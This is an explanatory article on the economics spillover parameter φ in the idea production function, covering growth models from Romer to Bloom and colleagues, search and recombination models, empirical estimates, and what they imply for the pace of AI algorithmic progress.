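# Does Past Algorithmic Progress in AI Make Further Progress Easier or Harder?

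## What does the spillover parameter measure?

The spillover parameter, written φ (phi), measures whether past discoveries make the next one easier, because researchers have more to build on, or harder, because someone has already made the easy ones. It is an exponent in an equation that links the pace of discovery to research effort and the stock of past discoveries. Economists developed the equation in the 1990s to explain the growth of whole economies, and researchers have since applied it to AI. In AI, the discoveries are algorithmic improvements, meaning better methods for building and running AI systems rather than more or faster chips. Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less computing power a developer needs to bring a model to the same level of performance.

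*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. For a language model, capability can be measured by "loss", a score for how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. The paper reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If A was 1 in 2019, it was 700 in 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months on average. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies the same method to Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose newer versions reach a given playing strength with less computation than older ones.

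We can't tell from a factor of 700 whether the work was getting easier or harder. Far more people and money were going into AI research in 2026 than in 2019, and a rapid rise in effort can hide a falling return on each unit of it. The equation is meant to separate the growth in effort from the change in return.

### The equation, term by term

Economists call it the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

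The left-hand side is the rate of discovery, or how much A rises per unit of time. Jones and Vollrath's textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth* builds the right-hand side in stages. In the simplest version, the rate of discovery equals the number of researchers multiplied by the rate at which each one finds new ideas. If that individual rate is constant, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, and past discoveries have no effect on it.

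Next, we let the individual rate depend on what people already know. Jones and Vollrath give calculus, the laser and the integrated circuit as discoveries that made later researchers more productive. But researchers may also find the most obvious ideas first, which makes later discoveries harder. The factor A^φ allows for either effect. Its exponent φ is an elasticity, meaning that when A rises by 1% and research effort stays the same, the rate of discovery changes by about φ percent. Doubling A raises the rate of discovery by 41% if φ is 0.5 and halves it if φ is −1.

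Economists call a positive φ "standing on shoulders", after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. They call a negative φ "fishing out", because fish get harder to catch as a pond empties. When φ = 0, the rate of discovery does not depend on A. Jones and Vollrath interpret this case as an exact balance between the two effects. Because φ measures only the net effect, both may be strong in a field where φ is close to zero.

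The exponent λ (lambda) applies to research effort, R. Two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery, and the second team then adds nothing to the stock. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it with a λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery by only 41%. Jones and Vollrath compare the effect to traffic, where each driver slows the others by a negligible amount but many drivers together cause a jam. A single researcher therefore sees no diminishing returns to their own effort, even where the field as a whole faces steep ones.

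The remaining constant, δ (delta), sets the scale and doesn't affect whether research gets easier or harder. R is research effort, measured in the growth models by the number of people doing research. In AI, it also includes the computing power used for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do research themselves.

Much of the literature on AI writes the same law in terms of percentage growth. Dividing both sides by A gives

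(1/A) dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(−β), with β = 1 − φ

and this is the form that Erdil and colleagues use. The exponent β (beta) is the difficulty exponent, and it carries exactly the same information as φ. Readers who move between the two notations can easily slip, though, because the zero points differ. A β above 0 means only that φ is below 1. Fishing out, in this notation, requires a β above 1.

### Why Romer set φ to 1, and why Jones objected

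The modern version of this equation goes back to Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which made the output of new designs proportional to both the human capital employed in research and the existing stock of designs. In the notation above, λ and φ both equal 1. Dividing both sides by A then cancels it from the right-hand side, so the percentage growth rate depends only on research effort. A research workforce of constant size can therefore keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling the workforce doubles that rate.

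Romer argued that an engineer today may have the same years of schooling as one a century ago but gets more done, because today's engineer can draw on a hundred more years of solved design problems. This supports a φ above zero, but not a φ of exactly 1. Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that this kind of theory could not settle whether research opportunities were petering out. He chose the proportional form partly because it made the algebra tractable and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities were shrinking.

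Charles Jones, another growth economist, thought the number of researchers over time provided the evidence. If percentage growth is proportional to research effort, growth should have risen with the number of researchers. Jones (1995) compared the two in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. Japan's rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Productivity growth over the same decades showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it declined in France and Japan. American income per person also grew at nearly the same rate across a longer period, by 1.81% a year between 1880 and 1929 and 1.75% a year between 1929 and 1987.

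The estimates of these growth rates are imprecise. Jones's 95% interval for the change in average American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. But on Romer's assumption, a fivefold increase in researchers would raise growth fivefold, and from a base of 1.8% that is a rise of about seven points, well outside the interval. Jones also addressed the objection that a single country is the wrong unit to test because ideas cross borders. Research staff had grown in all four countries he examined, and the mismatch remains when they are combined.

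Jones kept Romer's framework but let φ fall below 1, and he set out the modified model in full in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). The percentage growth rate of A is now δR^λ divided by A^(1 − φ). As A rises, the denominator grows, so growth slows unless the numerator keeps up. If research effort grows at a steady rate n, the two can grow at the same rate, and A eventually grows at the rate λn/(1 − φ). For example, if effort grows by 4% a year and λ is 1, technology eventually grows by 8% a year if φ is 0.5, by 4% if φ is 0, and by 2% if φ is −1. In each case, research effort rises while growth stays steady, as Jones saw in the data.

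So the historical record is evidence against φ = 1 but is consistent with a wide range of lower values. Jones and Vollrath stress that φ "may be positive and quite large". They add that the same evidence rules out values above 1, because growth would then have accelerated even with a constant population.

Not everyone accepted the repair, because it implies that percentage growth fades towards zero once the research workforce stops growing. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others found a way to keep φ at 1. They supposed that a bigger economy spreads its researchers over more product lines, so research effort per product doesn't rise and growth doesn't accelerate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out that this works only if the number of product lines rises in strict proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, the failed prediction of accelerating growth returns, and if it rises faster,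 long-run growth depends on population growth again. This objection seems fair, though it shows only that the rival models rest on a fragile assumption, which could still be true.

### The thresholds at 0 and 1

The behaviour of the equation changes at two values of φ, and discussions of AI often run them together.

The sign of φ determines how the yearly output of a fixed research workforce changes as the stock of ideas grows. The number of new ideas per year rises if φ is positive, falls if it is negative, and stays constant if it is zero. Jones and Vollrath illustrate the zero case with a workforce that produces one hundred new ideas a year. Those hundred ideas amount to 10% growth when the stock is 1,000, but only 1% when it has reached 10,000. The percentage growth rate therefore falls towards zero, even though researchers keep producing new ideas at the same absolute rate.

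With constant effort, the percentage growth rate falls over time if φ is below 1, stays the same if φ is exactly 1, and rises if φ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use these three cases to sort possible futures for AI into "fizzling out" (φ < 1), exponential growth (φ = 1), and self-sustaining acceleration (φ > 1).

Between the two thresholds, past discoveries help, but research still has diminishing returns. Each year's addition to A is larger than the last but a smaller percentage of the existing A. Someone could therefore correctly report either that past discoveries are helping researchers or that ideas are getting harder to find, depending on whether they looked at the additions or the percentages.

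The second phrase comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nick Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Its abstract, as reproduced in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, makes clear that the claim concerns exponential growth. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This steep rise in difficulty does not imply fishing out, because the absolute gains grew far more than the number of researchers. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies density about a million times, and the density gained each year rises by the same factor. If λ is 1 or less, 18 times as many researchers can raise yearly gains by at most a factor of 18. Almost all of the increase has to come from A^φ, so φ must be well above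 zero, which means that past progress made further gains easier even as ideas got harder to find in the paper's sense.

The same ambiguity appears in writing about AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents β as the obstacle that accelerating progress has to overcome, and illustrates it with one-off gains that researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Such gains are a natural example of fishing out, but a positive β is a much weaker claim. It holds for every φ below 1, including values at which earlier work helps a great deal.

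### A worked example with constant effort

Suppose that research effort never changes, that A starts at 1, and that A initially grows by 10% a year, so that dA/dt = 0.1 A^φ. Solving the equation gives the time A takes to double from any starting level a:

T = 10 × a^(1 − φ) × (2^(1 − φ) − 1) / (1 − φ)

The formula would divide by zero at φ = 1, where the doubling time is instead 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 years. The starting level affects the doubling time only through the factor a^(1 − φ). Each doubling starts from twice the level of the previous one, so it takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long.

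| φ | First doubling (years) | Second doubling (years) | Each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15 | 60 | 4 times as long | 3.9 million |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 times as long | 5,120 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 1.41 times as long | 187 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | the same | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0.71 times as long | 0.26 |

The first doublings at φ = 0.5 and φ = 1 differ by less than a year and a half, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart from a short, noisy record. By the tenth doubling, they are very different. Ten doublings are slightly more than the gain since GPT-2, so AI has already covered roughly this range, though with effort that was far from constant.

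The trend in doubling times reverses at φ = 1, not at φ = 0. Below 1 they lengthen, though more gradually at 0.5 than at −1, and above 1 they shorten. In the last row they shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit within the first 20 years. No real technology does that, so φ would probably fall before the formula reached its limit. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by letting the elasticity vary as technology advances, so a real acceleration can be temporary.

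When λ = 1, the fourth column also gives the factor by which research effort must grow per doubling to keep doublings coming at an even pace: 4 at φ = −1, 2 at φ = 0 and 1.41 at φ = 0.5. The stepping-on-toes effect (λ below 1) raises these factors, to 16, 4 and 2 at λ = 0.5. The returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), summarize this relationship between effort and progress in one number.

### The sign depends on the yardstick

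The sign of φ can depend on the scale used to measure A. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether A should be the measured efficiency series itself, its logarithm or its exponential. Even a milder change of scale matters. Suppose that φ is 0.25 when A is the inverse of compute, and that another researcher uses the square root of A instead. With the same history and the same effort, 1 − φ doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, so the second researcher finds a φ of −0.5 and concludes that past progress makes further progress harder (fishing out) rather than easier (standing on shoulders).

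This kind of rescaling doesn't move the threshold at φ = 1, because it multiplies 1 − φ by a positive number, so zero stays zero and a positive value stays positive. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) does change with the units of A, but if percentage growth slows on one such scale, it slows on all of them.

For AI there is also a practical reason to care more about percentage increases in A than absolute ones. Doubling A halves the compute a developer needs, whatever the starting level, but adding one unit saves a smaller share as A grows. Raising A from 700 to 701 saves only about a seventh of one percent. The sign of φ helps show how research builds on itself, provided one states the measure of A, but the distance between φ and 1 is more relevant to how fast AI improves.

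How far φ is below 1 matters for forecasts because AI systems now do some of the research on AI algorithms, so a higher A can itself increase research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a simple case in which all progress reduces the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, and finds that growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. A φ below 1 can meet that condition, so forecasters who expect AI to take over its own development need to know how far below 1 it is.

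## Why might past discoveries make later ones easier or harder?

The parameter φ measures the net effect of several mechanisms, including the reuse of old ideas and the time researchers need to learn their field.

### Reuse, tools and recombination

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, which isn't true of a machine. Romer's case for a positive φ depends on this. Software libraries are a clear example in machine learning. Researchers used to work out by hand how each part of a neural network contributed to its errors, and then write the code to correct it. Free libraries such as PyTorch now do this automatically, so everyone who uses them can skip work that their programmers did once.

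Other discoveries are tools that speed up research. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) call AI a "general purpose meta-technology", meaning a technology for discovering other technologies, and cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within AI research, coding tools shorten the time between having an idea and running an experiment. A tool that makes a human researcher faster raises output for a given effort, so its effect belongs in φ. But when an AI system does the research itself, its work belongs in research effort, R, and including it in φ too would count it twice.

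Researchers can also combine old ideas into new ones. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) compares this to an agricultural research station cross-pollinating existing plant varieties. According to the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison trying thousands of materials to find a light bulb filament.

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a combination of this kind. Google researchers published it in 2017. It uses attention, a method from machine translation for working out which words in a text bear on each other, and residual connections, shortcuts from image recognition that make deep networks easier to train. Later researchers combined the transformer with other ideas, such as "mixture of experts", a design from the early 1990s in which only part of a network works on each input. Because most developers now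 build on the same basic design, an improvement that one developer finds often works for the others too.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Tsur and Zemel (2006), restating Weitzman's model in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, note that A ideas can form A(A − 1)/2 pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If every pair produced something useful, growth would be faster than exponential.

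However, someone has to develop each combination, and in the model its chance of success depends on how much they spend on it. While combinations are scarce, a larger stock of ideas makes research spending more productive. Once there are more combinations than anyone can afford to develop, the cost of a useful idea levels off, and the rate of discovery depends only on spending. So φ is positive at first and then falls towards zero. Weitzman therefore argued that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to process potential ideas rather than to generate them. This makes recombination a weaker reason to expect a high φ than one might expect from the huge number of combinations.

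### Searching for a better draw

The best-known model of rising difficulty comes from Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). Kortum wanted to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant for forty years while research employment rose sharply. He modelled research as a series of random draws from a distribution of possible production techniques. A new technique is useful only if it beats the best one so far.

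*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an earlier version, sets out the steps. The first draw is always a record. The second beats the first with probability 1/2, and the tenth is the best of the ten with probability 1/10. Adding these probabilities gives an average of 2.9 records in the first 10 draws, 5.2 in the first 100 and 7.5 in the first 1,000. Each tenfold increase in total research therefore adds only about 2.3 records. If the number of draws per year grows by a steady percentage, records eventually arrive at a constant rate, which matches the flat patent numbers.

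This part of the argument holds for any continuous distribution. Charles Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, apart from some random variation. He compares it to the chance that today's temperature is the highest in K days of records. The shape of the distribution determines how large the records are, but not how often they occur.

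For example, suppose that the lowest possible productivity is 1 and that the chance of drawing a technique with a productivity above x is 1/x². This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. If the best technique so far has a productivity of 2, one draw in four will beat it, and those that do will be twice as good on average. Suppose for simplicity that every improvement is of this average size:

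| Best so far | Average draws to beat it | Gain | Gain per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 0.125 |

The gains get larger, but the number of draws needed to find each one rises faster. Each time the best technique gets twice as good, the rate of discovery halves, so φ is −1. The distribution is the same for every draw, so progress slows only because new draws have to beat a better technique, not because ideas are being used up.

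More generally, if the number of draws is proportional to research effort, a Pareto distribution with exponent β gives φ = 1 − β, and β equals the difficulty exponent. A smaller β means a thicker upper tail, so exceptionally good draws are more likely. If β is below 1, φ is positive, even though nobody in this model learns from earlier discoveries. A positive φ alone therefore doesn't show that researchers are building on each other's work. They may be searching a field where a few undiscovered ideas are extremely good.

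Kortum chose the Pareto distribution because no other makes the average percentage improvement the same at every level of technology. He needed this property to explain how a constant flow of patents could produce constant percentage growth. Other distributions lead to very different results:

| Upper tail of the distribution | Best of K draws grows in line with | Draws per doubling of the best | φ |
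|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto, exponent 1 | e^K | the same each time | 1 |
| Pareto, exponent 0.5 | K² | 1.41 times as many each time | 0.5 |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | K | 2 times as many each time | 0 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | √K | 4 times as many each time | −1 |
| Exponential | ln K | total draws must be squared | −ln K |

In the last row, the tail is so thin that no constant φ describes the search. After a thousand draws, researchers need a million in total to double their best result, and a trillion to double it again. The effective φ is about −7 after a thousand draws and −14 after a million. The first row reproduces Romer's assumption that φ = 1. Charles Jones derives this case but doesn't consider it realistic, partly because it implies far more inequality in firm size than economists observe.

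Nobody can observe the distribution of ideas that researchers haven't had yet. The search model can explain how φ might take a particular value, but we have to infer the actual value from the history of a field.

### Combinations as draws

Charles Jones also showed that progress can continue despite a thin tail if each draw is a recipe that combines ingredients. A recipe can include or leave out each ingredient, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. That is about a thousand for 10 ingredients, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40. Most of them may be useless, like "chicken ice cream", an example Jones repeats from a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof.

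If the productivity of recipes has an exponential tail, researchers have to square the number of recipes they draw to double their best result. Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of possible recipes, so the productivity of the best recipe grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. Steady percentage growth in ingredients therefore produces the same percentage growth in productivity.

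This argument assumes that researchers can evaluate all those recipes, and adding a forty-first ingredient gives them another trillion to evaluate. Jones assumes that the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated follows the idea production function, with its own φ that can be positive or negative, rather than modeling the evaluation of each recipe. Rising difficulty and standing on shoulders can therefore coexist in his model, but the model doesn't explain the sign of φ.

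Weitzman's limit on processing seems a serious objection here, unless researchers can rule out most combinations without testing them. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of search, as when AlphaFold narrows down the enormous number of ways a protein could fold. They also expect human judgment to remain important, especially where data are sparse.

The number of valuable new ideas should stay constant in Kortum's search model, where each idea is a large improvement, and grow exponentially in Jones's, where each is a small one. Jones finds that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. Kortum had found a flat trend in patents, but he left out inventions whose owners first sought a patent abroad, and he noted that including them would have produced a clear rise. The evidence seems to favour Jones's combinatorial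 model, although this depends on which patents one counts.

### One-off gains

In Kortum's model, researchers never use up the pool of ideas, but some real improvements work only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Text from the web contains many copies of the same passages, and a model usually learns less from each repetition. A developer who removes the copies saves computing power, but can't get the same saving again from the cleaned data.

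*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also mentions the balance between model size and training data. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Correcting this produced better models with the same computing power. Further adjustments improve models little, because performance changes only slightly near the best balance.

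These gains lower φ if researchers take the easiest ones first and new ones don't replace them. But a major discovery can create new opportunities. For example, the standard way of computing attention takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. This became an important problem only after the transformer made attention central to language models, and researchers have since found several ways to reduce the memory it needs.

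One discovery can have both effects. The DeepMind result used up most of the gain from rebalancing, but it also gave developers a better way to predict the performance of large models from small ones, so they can test later ideas with less compute.

### The time it takes to reach the frontier

Research might also slow down because the more there is to know in a field, the longer new researchers take to learn it. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, described this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). In his version of Newton's metaphor, anyone who wants to stand on the shoulders of giants "must first climb up their backs".

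Researchers can respond by studying longer, which leaves less time for discovery, or by specializing, which makes them depend on others. Benjamin Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed its architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

Benjamin Jones found both responses in American patent records. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, with increases in all 36 technology categories. Among inventors whose birth dates he could find, who were not a random sample, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also switched fields less often over time, which he took as evidence that inventors had become more specialized.

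In his growth model, this burden has much the same effect as fishing out. He suggests that it can be seen as either an explanation for fishing out or an additional drag. The second reading seems more useful for interpreting estimates of φ. Suppose researchers at the frontier find ideas as easily as ever, but getting there takes a larger part of each career. Discoveries per researcher will then fall, and an economist who measures research effort by counting researchers will estimate a lower φ, even though ideas are no harder to find.

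Longer training alone probably explains little of the decline in research productivity. If the age at which inventors start rises by 0.66 years per decade, they would start 3.3 years later after half a century, which is less than a tenth of a 35-year career. If the burden of accumulated knowledge is large, most of it must come from narrower expertise and the difficulty of working in teams.

The burden might also be much lighter for AI systems. Every person has to learn a field from the beginning, but a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes. An estimate of φ from human research could therefore be too low for research by AI, to the extent that it reflects the time people spend learning.

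### A net effect that can change

Kortum left knowledge spillovers out of his 1994 model to keep it simple. He suggested adding them by letting successful research improve the distribution researchers draw from. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on his model, does something similar by raising the productivity of the worst possible draw as the best technique improves.

In the earlier example with an exponent of 2, φ was −1 because the worst possible draw stayed at 1. If the worst draw instead stays at half the level of the best technique, one draw in four is always an improvement. A constant number of researchers then produces constant percentage growth, so φ is 1. If the worst draw rises only with the square root of the best technique, φ is 0. So φ depends on how fast researchers learn where to look, as well as on how rare good ideas are.

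Clancy (2018), in *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, found signs in more than 80 years of American patents that past inventions can make later ones both easier and harder. He treated each technology as a set of three components and followed 10,000 of these sets. After inventors patented a technology that used one set, patents that shared two of its three components became more common, which suggests that others had learned from the combination. Patents with all three components became less common, as one would expect if inventors had used up the best ideas. His results suggest that the learning effect was larger.

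The balance between these effects may shift over time. In *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (2018), Clancy found that the connections between patented technologies had become less novel since the 1950s. Inventors might be exhausting the known combinations without adding enough new ones. But a study that Charles Jones cites found that the share of patents with a new combination of technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. The two studies cover different periods, so it's hard to say whether the supply of new combinations is shrinking.

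AI could also make later discoveries easier or harder. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a process in which AI condenses existing knowledge and human researchers use the result to produce new ideas. Better AI leaves people with less to read, but it may also filter out information that would later have proved valuable. In the model, researchers' productivity first rises with the amount of condensed knowledge, because they have more to build on, and then falls, because they can't absorb it all. If the level of AI is held fixed, φ is above 1 before this peak and below 1 after it.

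In Mi and colleagues' model, faster AI progress lowers research productivity over an intermediate range, which they call the "AI trap", because the information lost through filtering matters more than the reduced reading load. Long-run growth still rises with the pace of AI progress in the model. However, they assume that AI can't produce fundamentally new ideas, which no longer fits systems that do research themselves. Filtering could still hurt such systems if they work from summaries of earlier experiments and miss a detail that later turns out to matter.

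## What have economists found outside AI?

The most influential study of the question, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), suggests that φ is strongly negative for the American economy as a whole and clearly positive for computer chips. In both cases, though, steady percentage growth has required more and more research.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage rate at which a technology improves, divided by the research effort behind it. If a technology keeps improving by 5% a year while the research effort doubles, research productivity has halved.

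Economists measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They adjust for wages because wages tend to rise as technology improves, so a growing budget may only reflect higher pay for the same number of researchers. As an OECD essay notes, the result differs from the actual number of researchers because research budgets also cover equipment and materials.

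They applied this measure to the whole economy and to individual technologies. They needed the individual cases because, in the product-line models of Young, Peretto and others, research productivity can fall for the whole economy while staying constant for every product. Following one product over time avoids this problem.

The cases aren't a random sample. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, Bloom and his coauthors say they looked into many more technologies but kept only those where they could match research spending to results. For example, they left out the price of light. Research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs has lowered it, and they didn't know how to capture all of that research in one series.

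We can calculate β from research productivity, which is the percentage growth rate of A divided by research effort. If λ is 1, research productivity equals δA^(−β), so β is the percentage rate at which research productivity falls divided by the percentage rate at which A grows. Therefore, φ is positive if A has risen by a larger factor than research productivity has fallen.

### The whole economy and computer chips

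For the whole economy, A is total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't explain by the amounts of labour and capital used. Bloom and colleagues find that American research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

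Bui (2025), in slides also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divides the 5.1% by productivity growth of about 1.5% a year and gets a β of 3.4. The original paper's summary table gives 3.1, which other researchers usually cite. These values put φ between −2.1 and −2.4, which is strong fishing out. A 10% rise in total factor productivity would then cut the rate of discovery from a given effort by about a fifth.

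The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but chips also improved much faster, so β is only about 0.2 and φ is about 0.8.

The sign stays the same under very different ways of counting research. Productivity fell 8-fold with a narrow definition of semiconductor research, 26-fold with a broad definition that gives less weight to conglomerates, and 347-fold if we count only Intel's research. A figure for one company might show that ideas are getting harder to find or that the company is getting worse at finding them, a question raised on the blog Nintil. Either way, the Intel figure implies a β of about 0.4 (13.6% divided by 35%), so φ would still be about 0.6.

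The low β for chips helps explain why companies kept expanding chip research even as its productivity fell sharply. If λ is 1, returns to research (r) are about 5 for chips, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of chip density. For the whole economy, r is about 0.3.

### Crops, medicine and firms

For crops, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of yields per acre between 1969 and 2009 with two measures of research. The narrow measure covers only work on better seeds, and the broad one adds crop protection, such as pesticides. For medicine, they used the number of clinical trials as a narrow measure of effort and the number of all related publications as a broad one. Bui reproduces the results:

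| Case | Effort rose by a factor of (narrow) | Research productivity fell by a factor of (narrow) | Effort rose by a factor of (broad) | Research productivity fell by a factor of (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0 | 52.2 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Soybeans | 23.4 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Cotton | 10.6 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Wheat | 6.1 | 11.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Cancer, all types | 14.1 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
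| Breast cancer | 16.3 | 22.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Heart disease | 24.2 | 25.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

American corn yields roughly doubled over these forty years. For φ to be positive, yields would have had to rise more than 12-fold even on the broad measure, so corn is a clear case of fishing out. The same is true of soybeans and wheat.

Cotton is an exception on the broad measure. A fall by a factor of 0.6 is a rise of about two-thirds, which implies a φ above 1. But broad cotton research grew so little that a temporary pickup in yields could have produced this result. On the narrow measure, φ is negative for cotton too.

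The medical figures need a different conversion. Life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage, so Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life saved. Research productivity is then the absolute gain per unit of effort, which is δA^φ if λ is 1. If productivity falls, φ is negative.

For cancer as a whole, however, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then declined, so no single φ describes the period well. At first, the benefits of earlier discoveries may have outweighed the loss of easy targets.

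Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual firms, measuring progress by growth in sales or employment. For 149 listed companies followed over four decades, research productivity measured by sales fell 40-fold. In census data on American manufacturers it fell only 2.2-fold, or 2.3-fold when they measured research by the number of scientists instead of spending. I would not infer much about φ from these figures, because a company's sales depend on its market and its age as well as its technology. Young firms often grow fast and then slow down, whatever happens to the supply of ideas.

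### Duplication and the wider literature

All these conversions assume that λ is 1. If it is lower, part of the fall in research productivity comes from duplicated work rather than from rising difficulty. For the whole economy, research effort grew by about 4.3% a year, and the growth rate of productivity shrank by about 0.8% of its value each year. This gives

β = (4.3λ + 0.8) / 1.5

At λ = 0.5, β is about 2 and φ is about −1. φ becomes positive only if λ is below about 0.2. For chips, φ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 at λ = 0.5. Duplication therefore narrows the gap between the two cases, but φ would have the same sign in both only if duplication were extreme.

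Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, examine the two exponents. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) finds a strong standing-on-shoulders effect, with φ positive but below 1. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) looks at λ, and Erdil and colleagues describe its result as fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort.

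According to the University of Porto, where Neves teaches, estimates of φ tend to be lower in studies that cover rich economies or use only regional data, and higher in studies that use industrial data or allow for knowledge from abroad.

A strongly positive average φ seems to contradict the estimate of −2.1 for the American economy. A low λ could explain part of the difference, and the way studies measure A could explain more. Many count patents instead of using total factor productivity. If the stock of patents grows by 5% a year and productivity by 1.5%, a β of 3.4 when A is productivity becomes only about 1 when A is the stock of patents, which puts φ near zero. An average over studies with different measures is therefore weak evidence about the sign of φ, though the average is below 1, as Bloom and colleagues also found.

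### What counts as an idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make the most detailed criticism of Bloom and colleagues in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They argue that whether research productivity has fallen depends on how one defines an idea. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose 64,197-fold, because the yearly increase in transistors was 1,155,546 times larger at the end of the period.

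Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is a convenience and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. The two calculations give about the same φ. With λ at 1, A^φ rose 64,197-fold while A rose about 1,155,546-fold, and the ratio of their logarithms gives a φ of 0.79. The percentages give about 0.8.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes between cases. Bloom and colleagues use absolute gains for life expectancy because it has risen roughly in a straight line, but percentage gains for crop yields, which have also risen in a straight line. This is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", since that claim combines different measures. But crops show fishing out even when measured by absolute gains. If corn yields rose by the same amount each year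 while seed research grew 23-fold, the absolute gain per unit of effort fell 23-fold.

The criticism is stronger for medicine, where it's less clear what A should be. Guzey and colleagues suggest treating life expectancy as the logarithm of the number of ideas, partly because the risk of death rises steeply with age, so each extra year may be harder to gain. On that assumption, they calculate that medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

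### Doubts about the economy-wide figure

The estimate for the whole economy depends on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues think economists should never use to measure innovation. Nobody observes it directly, and Erdil and colleagues list several choices that affect its measured value, including how much growth economists attribute to better education and how they divide income between labour and capital. Some models also separate technology from the misallocation of resources. If workers and capital have moved to more productive uses over time, some of the measured growth didn't come from new ideas, and the true A has grown more slowly than measured productivity.

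According to Bui's summary, Bloom and colleagues reply that measurement error would have to be enormous to overturn their conclusion. Research effort in their data typically grows by 5–7% a year, so it doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would also have had to double every 10 to 15 years. Underestimating growth by the same number of percentage points every year wouldn't produce that pattern.

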